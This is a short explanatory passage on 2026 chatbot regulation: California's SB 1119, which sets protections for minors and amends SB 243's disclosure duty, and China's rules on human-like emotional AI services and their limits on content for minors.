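In September 2026, California's governor signed another law, SB 1119. It introduces time limits for minors, safety plans, and alerts to parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It also amends the section that contains SB 243's disclosure duty (LegiScan, 2026, *CA SB1119*). New California laws normally take effect the following January, so the section's earlier wording is probably still in force in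 December 2026.

China's rules on human-like AI services came into force on 15 July (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). They apply to services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication to provide sustained emotional interaction (Jiang, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, 2026). A talking companion would presumably count, but an assistant that only sets timers probably wouldn't.

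These rules go beyond disclosure. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* (2026) classifies Article 10 as a design requirement. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that services also may not generate content for minors that could trigger extreme emotional responses. A regulator might apply that ban to a sobbing voice as well as to upsetting words, but it would be hard to justify applying it to a voice that only sounds fond of the user.
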